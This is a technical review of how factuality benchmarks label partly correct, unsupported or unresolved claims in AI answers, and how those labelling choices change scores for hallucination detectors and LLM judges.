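The wrong year makes the first statement false, so a detector should flag it. Imprecise values need a tolerance. One workable rule is to round the true value to the precision claimed in the sentence. Eight years rounds to ten, so "about ten years" passes and "exactly ten years" fails. For the Chemistry prize, "around 1910" is acceptable but "in 1910" is not. Some fields need a tighter tolerance, since a rounded drug dose may be dangerous. Wording can also be imprecise. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), which tests how models answer questions that a supplied text only partly covers, counts changing "most" to "all" as an unsupported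 claim.

The phrase "with her husband Pierre" is true but leaves out Henri Becquerel, who received half of the 1903 prize while the Curies shared the other half. A reader could easily conclude that the couple won it alone. Checking the atomic claims individually won't reveal the problem, because they are all true. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, notes that splitting a statement can preserve its truth but lose what it implies. An annotator could write out the implied claim, "Only Marie and Pierre Curie won the 1903 Physics prize", and mark it contradicted. The label would then depend on a guess about what readers infer, and annotators may guess differently.

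An incomplete answer leaves out facts without suggesting anything false. Whether the omission matters depends on the question, and a detector that scores the statements in an answer has no statement to flag. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) therefore measures completeness separately, as the share of relevant facts that an answer covers. Models did substantially worse on this measure than on factual precision, so a labeler who counts omissions as errors will probably mark far more answers wrong.

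Some scales merge several of these cases. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), which draws on the work of the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, uses a scale in which "half true" means that a statement is partially accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context. Someone testing a detector can't tell from this label whether the statement contained anything false.

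### Verdicts on a single claim

A binary label puts the 1910 claim in the same class as a claim that Curie won a prize she never received. This is harsh but clear, and it suits a detector meant to flag anything false.

A three-way label adds a middle category, whose meaning varies between benchmarks. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used "partial support" for sentences that a cited passage supports only in part. The second Curie sentence would get this label if the passage dated the Chemistry prize to 1911. It would also get this label if the passage covered only the Physics prize, although such a passage gives no reason to think the sentence wrong.

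The middle category is also hard to apply consistently. Human assessors and GPT-4o judged the same 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages and chose the same category for 56% of them. The humans chose "partial" for 25% of the pairs and "no support" for 35%, while GPT-4o chose "partial" for 36% and "no support" for 18%. Thakur and colleagues weight full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0, so average support is 0.53 from the human labels and 0.64 from GPT-4o's labels.

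Schemes that separate contradicted claims from those with insufficient evidence can be ambiguous too. In the prompt for *ElementCheck* (2026), a claim is refuted if the search results contradict some part of it and none support that part. It lacks enough evidence if some part cannot be verified. Suppose the claim is that Curie won the Chemistry prize in 1910 and heard the news at breakfast. If the search results give 1911 and do not mention breakfast, the claim meets both definitions. Guidelines need to state which label takes precedence, and for testing an error detector it should be "refuted".

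The annotation scale in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) avoids this confusion. It runs from −1 to 1, with negative scores for claims that must be false even though parts are probably true, and positive scores for claims that lack some evidence but probably contain nothing false. The 1910 claim would score below zero. Even on this scale, the claim about Pierre would score 1 despite its misleading omission.

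How partial labels are handled does not always affect a comparison of systems. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of diagnoses for emergency patients, systems ranked in the same order whether partially supported diagnoses were counted as wrong or excluded from the precision calculation. Among systems that suggested many diagnoses, most of the wrong ones were absent from the patient's record, so the choice of rule affected few of them.

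### Fractions and weights

Factual precision, the fraction of supported claims, uses every verdict, but a single serious error barely affects the score of a long answer. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues measured this with answers to 6,733 questions in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025). A language model falsified the most important piece of information in each answer and changed as little else as possible. For example, one altered answer called the Apache leader Geronimo a leader of the Sioux. On questions with a single correct answer, the average FActScore fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. The answers contained about 22 claims each, so the drop corresponds to little more than one claim. Deleting the key information instead of falsifying it left the score almost unchanged, at 82.8%.

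One remedy is to weight claims by importance. Wanner and colleagues had a language model mark the claims that were vital to answering the question, and calculated factual precision on those alone. The same falsification lowered this score from 72.8% to 48.7%. The benefit was much smaller for open-ended requests such as biographies, where the score fell from 82.7% to 75.4%. These answers had about 11 vital claims each, and it's unclear whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation.

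Importance to the question is different from the harm an error could do. *VetScore* uses harm ratings from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient):

score = 1 − (sum of h^2.426 over unsupported claims) / (sum of h^2.426 over all claims)

Here h is a claim's harm rating. The exponent makes one claim rated 5 count as much as four claims rated 1, 2, 3 and 4 together. For example, a passage with a drug dose rated 5 and three background claims rated 2 scores 0.25 if only the dose is unsupported, and 0.92 if only one background claim is. Factual precision is 75% in both cases.

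Weighting claims by harm also introduces errors. Veterinary experts agreed less about harm (alpha 0.46) than about whether the source supported a claim (0.62). With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, a version of the method that ignored harm matched the experts' harm-weighted scores for whole answers slightly better than the full method did (rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.77). The full method was better at estimating the total unsupported harm in a passage (0.74 against 0.67).

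How serious an error is also depends on what the answer is for. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) describes a method for grading long answers that mostly gives no credit where key information is missing but half credit where it is wrong. Treating wrong information as less serious than missing information may suit an exam but would be dangerous for drug doses. Recording importance separately from truth, as the annotators did for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), lets users apply their own weights.

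### When one bad part condemns the whole

The strictest-label rule marks a whole answer wrong if any part of it is wrong. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of answers based on long documents, counts a response as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps this rule in an updated version of the benchmark. Both count responses that fail to address the request as inaccurate, so a model can't score well by writing almost nothing.

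Marking an answer wrong whenever any of its claims is flagged amplifies a labeler's false alarms. Suppose the labeler wrongly flags each correct claim with probability f, independently of the others. The labeler clears all n claims in a fully correct answer with probability (1 − f)^n, so the answer is marked wrong with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. For 30 claims and a 5% false-alarm rate, this is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

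| Correct claims wrongly flagged | 5-claim answer | 10-claim answer | 30-claim answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |

The labeler would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.35% of correct claims to mark at most 10% of correct 30-claim answers wrong. Factual precision is much less sensitive to such errors, since a false alarm rate of 5% lowers the average score of correct answers only from 100% to 95%.

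Because the effect grows with length, it can make a useless detector look good. For example, if equal numbers of 5-claim and 30-claim answers, all entirely correct, are labeled with the 5% rate, a detector that simply scores long answers higher than short ones would reach an AUC of 0.78.

Errors compound in the same way within a claim. In one of its experiments, *MiniCheck* counted a claim as supported only if all its atomic facts were, and a claim typically had two to four. If 5% of correct facts were wrongly rejected, between 10% and 19% of correct claims would be too.

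Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A labeler that opens a page about the wrong John Smith may reject every claim in an answer about the right one. When false alarms cluster like this, they affect fewer answers, so 79% is probably too high for a real labeler with a 5% false-alarm rate. Data from Wanner and colleagues suggest that clustering can be considerable. Their unaltered answers to single-answer questions had 4.3 vital claims on average, of which about 73% were supported. If unsupported claims were spread independently, about 75% of these answers would contain at least one, but only 45% did. Some of the difference may arise because answers vary in how many vital claims they have. The strictest-label rule is still of limited use, even when applied only to vital claims, because it caught 90% of the falsified answers but also rejected 45% of the unaltered ones, some of which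 may have contained real errors.

The rule does make missed errors less harmful. A labeler that finds only 70% of wrong claims will still mark 97% of answers with three wrong claims as wrong. Checking each flagged claim again is a sensible compromise. If a second labeler also has a 5% false alarm rate and errs independently of the first, requiring both to flag a claim reduces the 79% to about 7%. Labelers can also abstain when they are unsure. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* found that abstaining on part of a claim harmed the verdict on the whole claim much less than a confident mistake did. Abstaining helps only if the rule does not count it as an error.

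Whole-answer results can also understate an improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. Correcting one of two errors in a response reduces the number of false claims, but the response still counts as containing an error. In the chart comparing o3 with gpt-5-thinking, the whole-response figure improved more than the claim-level figure, but it counts only major errors.

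### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Even with a clear definition of "partly correct", a labeler may look for the wrong thing. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, studied LLM judges, language models prompted to give verdicts. The judges compared an answer with a reference answer and called it supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that omitted part of the reference counted as partially supported. Zhang tried four designs, each using a single prompt:

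- **Answer-side:** the judge splits the answer into claims and checks each against the reference.
- **Holistic:** the judge assesses the whole answer for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without splitting it.
- **Reference-side:** the judge splits the reference into claims and checks whether the answer covers each one.
- **Two-sided:** the judge splits both.

The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two answers per question. The first answer was an exact copy of the reference and was labeled supported. For TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the second answer was wrong and was labeled unsupported. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several valid answers, and QAMPARI has questions answered by a list. For these two, Zhang made the second answer by keeping only the first half of the correct answers, and labeled it partially supported.

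On ASQA, the judges recognised the following shares of the partial answers:

| Judge | Answer-side | Holistic | Reference-side | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 62.0% | not run | not run |

One question asked when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gave a date in 1923 and added that work on the arch began in 1928. The partial answer gave only the 1923 date. Opus with the answer-side design found that date in the reference and returned "supported", because its list of claims came from the answer and didn't include the 1928 date. A list of the reference's claims includes both dates, which makes the omission obvious.

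With exact copies included, splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than holistic judging on ASQA, and used 28% to 29% more tokens. On QAMPARI, the holistic and reference-side designs were both more than 99% accurate, while the answer-side design ranged from 92.8% to 97.5%. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the answer-side design was at least as accurate as the holistic one for every judge, and significantly more accurate for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet. Zhang suggests that checking claims one by one helps a judge notice contradictions but not omissions.

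The holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the main answer-side prompt did not, which might explain the gap between their results. Zhang tested this on 50 ASQA answers with an answer-side prompt reworded to ask for completeness. Opus stayed at 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the holistic prompt.

The ranking of the designs also depended on how strict the labels were. Zhang labeled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all of them partial ASQA answers that seemed correct, though not exhaustive. One correctly gave the date when the states ratified the 13th Amendment, as the question asked, but omitted its earlier passage through Congress. Opus matched 59 of the 60 constructed labels with the reference-side design, 55 with the holistic design and 53 with the answer-side design. It matched 50, 52 and 54 of Zhang's labels, respectively.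 The ranking reversed in the same way for GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite.

Zhang removed known content from a correct answer, so the constructed labels are good evidence of whether a judge notices that something is missing. They are much weaker evidence of whether it detects factual errors, because the partial answers contain no deliberate falsehoods and no answer was built to combine true statements with one wrong detail, as the Curie answer does. Exact copies of the reference are also easy to accept, and every design accepted them at least 94% of the time.

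One person labeled the sample by hand and may have seen the judges' verdicts, and the answer-side and holistic designs differ by only one or two answers. The sample shows that a stricter or looser definition can reverse a ranking, but not which design is best at judging truth.

### Which rule suits which question about a detector

Binary labels on claims are the best way to test whether a detector spots false statements. One contradicted detail should make a claim wrong, imprecise values should pass if they fall within a stated tolerance, and omissions should not count as errors. If the detector instead estimates how unreliable an answer is overall, its score should be compared with the fraction of the answer's claims that are wrong.

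The strictest-label rule suits a detector that decides whether to withhold an answer, since one serious error can be enough reason to withhold it. The rule should apply only to claims that matter, and only after each flagged claim has been checked a second time. Results should be reported separately for short and long answers, because a detector could otherwise raise its score just by responding to length.

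For medical or other high-risk uses, reporting recall separately for severe errors is safer than combining all errors into one weighted score. Experts disagree about severity, and a weighted score hides how much the result depends on their ratings.

Completeness needs its own labels, preferably made by taking a reference that contains everything the answer should cover and splitting it into claims. Treating incomplete answers as factual errors would penalise a detector for not flagging true statements.

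## Finding evidence, and what to do when there is none

A labeler can mark the 1910 claim as contradicted only if it finds a source that dates Marie Curie's Chemistry prize to 1911. If its search misses every such source, it still has to give the claim a label. A labeler can also mark a true claim as an error because its search missed the supporting evidence.

### From a claim to a verdict

An automated labeler first writes a search query, such as "Marie Curie Nobel Prize Chemistry year". Leaving out the claim's incorrect year, 1910, is sensible because including it may bring up pages about Otto Wallach, who won the prize that year. The labeler then retrieves candidate pages or passages. Keyword search ranks them by the words they share with the query, dense retrieval ranks them by similarity of meaning, and hybrid retrieval combines the two rankings.

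An LLM judge can read only a limited amount of text, so the labeler selects a few passages. The judge compares them with the claim and gives a verdict. If the passages aren't enough to decide, the labeler can search again or record insufficient evidence.

Any of these steps can fail, and the final verdict alone doesn't show which one did. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tracked the known evidence for 293 claims from the search to the verdict, using a small 9-billion-parameter model as the judge. They first searched tiny collections that held little besides the evidence the original annotators had chosen. One search delivered complete evidence to the judge for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the benchmarks label as supported or refuted. The judge had complete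 evidence for 33 of these. It gave no definite verdict on 15 of the 33, and automatic checks on its replies overturned its definite verdict on the other 18.

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted it, but then gave the verdict "supported". An automatic check found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". That verdict therefore doesn't always mean that evidence was missing.

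Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when Pavlíček and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia or a large web archive for evidence on each claim. Letting the system search repeatedly did not recover the loss. The exact figures may not carry over to other labelers, because they tested the system on claims they had used to develop it, and a larger judge might do better.

Judges also make the opposite mistake of deciding without evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), judges received only passages collected for other claims. A 9-billion-parameter judge still gave a definite verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter judge on 21. The reference labels matched 27 of the 43 verdicts and 17 of the 21, so the judges were probably relying partly on memory. Labels made this way may be correct, but the evidence stored with them doesn't support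 them.

### SAFE and its comparison with people

Many later labelers are modelled on SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2024, using GPT-3.5-turbo and Google Search. After decomposition and decontextualisation, SAFE drops the claims it classifies as irrelevant. For each remaining claim it runs five searches by default, using the results of earlier searches to write the next query. It then labels the claim according to whether the results support it. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAFE cost $0.49 and took almost 29 minutes per answer when the steps ran one after another.

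The DeepMind team compared SAFE's verdicts with human labels for about 16,000 claims. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the two matched 72% of the time. The team also reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. If those 100 are typical, SAFE was wrong on 24% of the disputed claims, or nearly 7% of all claims. The true figure could be higher, because SAFE and the humans may have made the same mistakes on claims where they agreed, which the team did not review.

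The paper described this performance as "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, objected that beating underpaid crowd workers is different from beating professional fact-checkers, whom the study did not test. The human annotators, who labeled biographies for FActScore, also had to use Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web. Some of SAFE's wins may therefore reflect better evidence rather than better judgment. The result also may not hold for topics other than biographies.

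Zhao and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving three annotators full access to the internet. SAFE matched the annotators' majority verdict on 84% of 786 claims from biographies, while FActScore's automatic checker matched it on 70%. Zhao and colleagues' own method, BAFE, matched it on 89%. BAFE checks a claim against one Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if that page does not support the claim. They found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned duplicate results, and they suggest that the extra results sometimes distracted the judge.

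FActScore's checker did worst mainly because it used only one page. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't confirm this, so the checker counted the claim as unsupported, although the film's page confirms it.

*FactAlign* (2024), which presents a method for training models to be more factual, replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia searches to save money. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims, and the paper concludes that the change had very little impact. However, counts can correlate without the same claims receiving the same labels, and the correlation was weaker for unsupported claims, which are the ones an error detector has to find.

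### From search snippets to whole pages

SAFE reads search snippets, the short extracts that a search engine displays under each link. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) report an average of about 24 words per snippet and 7,054 per web page. Their labeler, also called FaStfact, downloads the pages, splits them into chunks and gives the judge the chunks most relevant to the claim.

FaStfact illustrates the benefit of reading full web pages instead of search snippets with the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. The snippets contained growth figures for scattered years, so VeriScore's judge found too little evidence. One of the full pages had a table showing sales of 297 million phones in 2010 and 1,424 million in 2015, an average growth of about 37% a year, so the claim is false. FaStfact's judge correctly rejected it, but because growth had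 varied from year to year, which is a weaker reason than the 37% average.

FaStfact also came closest to human scores on a benchmark of 400 long answers. The score in the table combines factual precision with a penalty for finding too many or too few supported claims:

| Labeler | Score | Difference from human score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.792 | |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | −0.012 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | +0.107 |
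| SAFE | 0.960 | +0.168 |

These results are weak evidence for the value of whole pages. The human annotators made their labels by reviewing FaStfact's output, which probably biased the labels in its favor. FaStfact also extracts claims differently from the other methods, and it skips the search when its model is confident about a claim, as it did for about two-thirds of the claims in Wan and colleagues' evaluation of GPT-4o. If thin snippets were the main problem, SAFE and VeriScore should have left more true claims unsupported and scored too low, but both scored too high. The smartphone example is better evidence that whole pages can help, although it's only one claim.

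### Contradicted, not found and impossible to check

A labeler may fail to find support for a claim for quite different reasons:

| Claim | What the labeler finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. | A page giving the year as 1911 | Contradicted |
| She wrote to her sister on the day she heard about the prize. | No mention of a letter | Insufficient evidence |
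| Her second prize was a greater achievement than her first. | Opinions on both sides | Cannot be checked |

Only the first verdict means that the claim is false. The second claim is either true or false, and a better search might show which. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that whether the available evidence is sufficient is a separate question from whether the claim is true. No search would settle the third claim.

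The absence of a claimed fact from a source can still be evidence against it if the source would normally mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as not supported. A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. In another seven cases, the annotators had read the whole page and found no mention of the claimed fact. One claim was that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. This is fairly good evidence against the claim, since such pages usually list film roles. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity. His page doesn't mention any donations, but this is weak evidence because encyclopedias often leave them out.

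Three of the 30 labels were wrong, typically because the annotator had checked only the subject's own page. For example, the page about the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but his own page does not.

Many benchmarks nevertheless merge "not found" with "wrong". FActScore's "not supported" label covers both, and the pipeline that Obeso and colleagues used to label entities counts insufficient evidence as hallucination. The effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of claims that are truly wrong and m the share of correct claims for which the search finds no support. If the labeler makes no other mistakes, the share it labels as wrong is:

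p + m × (1 − p)

Suppose 5% of a model's claims about each person are wrong. For a famous person, the search might miss support for 2% of the correct claims. The labeler then marks 6.9% of all claims as wrong, and 72% of those labels are right. For an obscure person, the search might miss support for 40% of the correct claims. The labeler then marks 43% of all claims as wrong, and only 12% of those labels are right. The model's measured error rate is over six times higher for the obscure person, even though its true error rate is the same for both.

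Something similar shows up in real data. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. They then checked claims against the Wikipedia page for each subject that had one:

| Links from the first article | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
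| 1 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

If a benchmark merged the last two columns, its error rate would rise from 6% to 44%, even though the share of refuted claims did not rise. The first row covers only ten articles, but the trend continues through the larger groups below it.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model has learned facts about obscure subjects that the evaluation cannot confirm. That may be partly true, but their data aren't enough to establish it, because false claims about obscure people are also hard to refute. A page too short to confirm true details is usually too short to contradict false ones. The judge's "refuted" label was also its least reliable. A human reviewer checked 99 of the judge's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 for each label, and considered only 24 of the claims refuted.

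The same uncertainty affects FActScore's finding that ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the rarest. ChatGPT probably did invent more about people it had little information about, but a merged label can't show how much of the drop came from invention and how much from short Wikipedia pages. Detectors may respond to obscurity too, so using these wrong labels to score them is especially troublesome.

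### A benchmark that controls time and sources

JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark published in October 2026, separates these verdicts and records the conditions behind each. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues describe it in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They took 85 questions based on misleading information from Japanese social media and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven models. The answers yielded 1,913 claims.

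Every label has a reference time, the date for which the verdict is meant to hold. This is the day the evidence was collected, unless the claim specifies a date. For example, the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money is refuted as of 15 February 2026.

The evidence could come only from a fixed list of 1,397 web domains. The list covers government bodies, universities, companies, news organisations and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. A language model wrote one query per claim, and the annotators received up to ten of the resulting pages. Three professional annotators labeled every claim and recorded the passage they relied on:

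| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | 559 | 29.2% |
| Cannot be evaluated | 175 | 9.1% |

Annotators had an average of 9.4 candidate pages per claim, and only two of the 1,913 claims had none, but the pages often didn't settle the question. A better query or a longer search might have found evidence to settle some of the 559 unsettled claims. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the only query, the search excluded PDF files, and annotators could not follow links or use pages behind a paywall.

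If we leave out the claims that cannot be evaluated, the share of false claims could be between 14% (if every unresolved claim is true) and 47% (if every one is false). If a benchmark merged "refuted" with "not enough information", its reported error rate would be 47%.

When annotators disagreed, a "supported" or "refuted" verdict took precedence over "not enough information", even if only one annotator had chosen it. This makes sense because that annotator had found a passage the others may have missed, but it lets one person's misreading decide the label. Two further annotators relabeled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. The new annotators received the passage used for the original verdict, so this was a good test of how people read the evidence but not of whether the search had missed any.

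The labels cost about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $86 per answer, and the three annotators together spent nine minutes on each claim. FActScore's human labels were far cheaper, but its annotators used only Wikipedia and usually worked alone.

The annotators also rated each claim's importance. A quarter of the claims were "main" claims, which directly answer the question. About 65% were "sub" claims, which add related information, and the rest were irrelevant. Niwa and colleagues then asked six models to check the claims using text from the pages that the annotators had cited:

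| Model | Accuracy on all claims | Main claims | Sub claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9% | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8% | 56.3% | 68.7% |

All six models were less accurate on main claims than on other claims, and the gap was statistically significant for three of them, including Sonnet 5. The mix of verdicts was almost the same for both kinds of claim, so it doesn't explain the gap. An LLM judge with 75% overall accuracy may therefore be less than 75% accurate on the claims readers care about most.

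The models also did better with less text. Replacing the deciding passage with a longer extract from the same page lowered macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, by 0.03 to 0.12. Making the models choose among several pages lowered it further for the four smaller models but hardly at all for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5. Whole pages may contain the missing evidence, as in the smartphone example, but a weak model can overlook it.

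### Labels that expire

A correct label can become wrong if the underlying fact changes, such as who heads a company or what a service costs. In JSFactCheckBench, 46% of the questions have answers that could change.

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem in five older short-answer benchmarks. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions had outdated reference answers. One 2023 benchmark still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. Across eight models, outdated reference answers penalised an up-to-date response on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. These figures are approximate because the paper's automatic search for current answers was only about 90% accurate.

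An outdated label can penalise a detector in the same way. Suppose an answer from 2024 correctly names a company's chief executive, who then leaves. A detector that searches the web in 2026 may flag the claim, and the benchmark will count this as a false alarm. The flag is a mistake only if the detector was supposed to judge the claim as of 2024.

Providing the reference time makes the task clear, but a model may not use it well. When Niwa and colleagues added the date to the prompt, macro-F1 changed by up to 0.06, and the change was significant for only three of the six models. For claims whose truth can change over time, the benchmark should also save the evidence as it stood on that date, since a later search may no longer find it. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that the search engine used in SAFE suits a different task, checking claims against current information.

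### Which sources to trust

A labeler that accepts any web page as evidence will sometimes label a popular myth as supported. Blocking known unreliable sites helps, but still lets in unlisted ones. JSFactCheckBench uses a stricter list of allowed domains, although a reliable domain can still contain an inaccurate page.

Strict source lists also leave more claims unresolved. For subjects without a Wikipedia page, Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 selected domains and found no usable evidence for 28% of the subjects. If a benchmark doesn't separate "not found" from "wrong", stricter lists will therefore cause more claims about obscure subjects to be labeled wrong.

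Reliable sources may contradict each other or themselves. Min and colleagues describe a Wikipedia page about the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala. A table on the page lists one award for his first film as director, while the text mentions several and cites a news article that doesn't support this. A labeler that saw only the text would mislabel a claim about these awards. FaStfact has a separate verdict for conflicting evidence but counts it as unsupported in the final score. It would be better to send such claims to adjudication, where a reviewer can trace each statement to its origin. Counting the pages on each side is a poor way to settle the conflict, because many of them may have copied the same mistake.

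Some web pages already give a verdict on the claim being checked, such as an article about it by a fact-checking organisation. Such an article can be excellent evidence for labelling the claim, but it can inflate the test score of an automated fact-checker that searches the web, because the system may only have to copy the article's conclusion. Most claims in AI answers have no such article, so the system would do worse in ordinary use than in the test. Niwa and colleagues excluded two fact-checking sites for this reason, though the search could still return a newspaper article debunking the same claim.

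Wikipedia avoids some of these problems, but a claim it supports is not necessarily true. Min and colleagues deliberately chose support by Wikipedia as their narrower standard, arguing that factual precision should be measured against a source that users trust. Their labels are better suited to testing whether a detector can predict what Wikipedia supports than whether it can find false statements, because Wikipedia contains some errors and omits many true facts. For biographies, the omissions seem to be the larger problem, because Zhao and colleagues attribute FActScore's 70% agreement with annotators who used the internet mainly to Wikipedia's limited coverage.

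### Scoring a detector when some claims are unresolved

Even a careful search leaves some claims unresolved, and the way a benchmark counts them can change a detector's score dramatically. Suppose that, out of 100 claims, the evidence supports 60, contradicts 10 and is insufficient for 30. A detector flags 6 of the supported claims, 8 of the contradicted ones and 9 of the unresolved ones:

| Treatment of unresolved claims | Precision | Recall |
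|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 74% | 43% |
| Count them as right | 35% | 80% |
| Leave them out | 57% | 80% |

Leaving unresolved claims out of the main result is usually the best choice, because it avoids guessing whether they are true. But the remaining claims will be mostly about well-documented subjects, so the result may not hold for obscure ones. Researchers should report how many claims they left out and how often the detector flagged them. They should also have people search more thoroughly for evidence on a random sample of the unresolved claims. If most of the sampled claims turn out to be true, counting all unresolved claims as errors would be badly misleading.

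## Language models as labelers

The prompt for an LLM judge contains instructions, a claim, the evidence and a list of allowed verdicts. The model generates its reply one token at a time, and a program reads the verdict from a fixed place in the reply. This process does not guarantee that the verdict follows from the evidence.

Some labelers add automatic checks for this reason. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the checks compared each verdict with the judge's own assessment of the passages and overturned some verdicts. On 100 real-world claims, the checks lowered accuracy by six percentage points to 65%, compared with 66% for always answering "refuted".

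### Answering from memory

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 language-model judges follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. The judges had to decide whether a candidate answer was correct according to the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. For example, if the new reference gives 1925 as the year Marie Curie won the Chemistry prize, a judge should accept "She won it in 1925" and reject "She won it in 1911", even though 1911 is the true year.

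The table shows some of the results on science questions, with each reference replaced by a random answer of the same type:

| Judge | Accuracy with true reference | Accuracy with false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

With the false references, a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and one that relied entirely on correct learned answers would score zero. Most of the judges' errors were rejections of answers that matched the false reference. The drop in score almost disappeared when the false reference matched the answer the model had learned, so the judges could do the task but gave learned answers priority over the reference. Larger models were not consistently better, and more detailed instructions did not solve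 the problem.

These were the hardest conditions in the study. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o scored 77.1% on the same dataset. A judge that ignores a false reference can also still give a correct label, so the test overstates the harm to factuality benchmarks. The risk is greatest when the evidence is correct but the judge's memorized facts are out of date, such as who runs a company.

A judge can also label something false because it can't recall it. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models could spot invented entries in scientific bibliographies. Without a search tool, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of genuine entries, mostly for papers from 2021 to 2023. It wrongly flagged 75.9% of genuine entries for papers from 2024 and 2025.

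When GPT-5.1 could look up the older entries in three databases, it caught 96.7% of the invented ones, up from 83.7% without search, but its false positive rate rose to 47.8%. The model tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging an entry only when several databases lack it or its details conflict with a record.

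### Reading too literally

A judge may have the right passage and still reject a correct claim because the wording differs. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 claims taken directly from scientific papers, so the right verdict was always "supported". The researchers inspected 150 of the models' errors. In 83 cases (55%), the model had found the right passage but rejected the claim because a small detail, such as an exact count, was not repeated word for word. Another 54 errors came from missing passages and 13 from unreadable replies. Judges may also be too lenient on false claims, but this test could not detect that because every claim was true to its paper.

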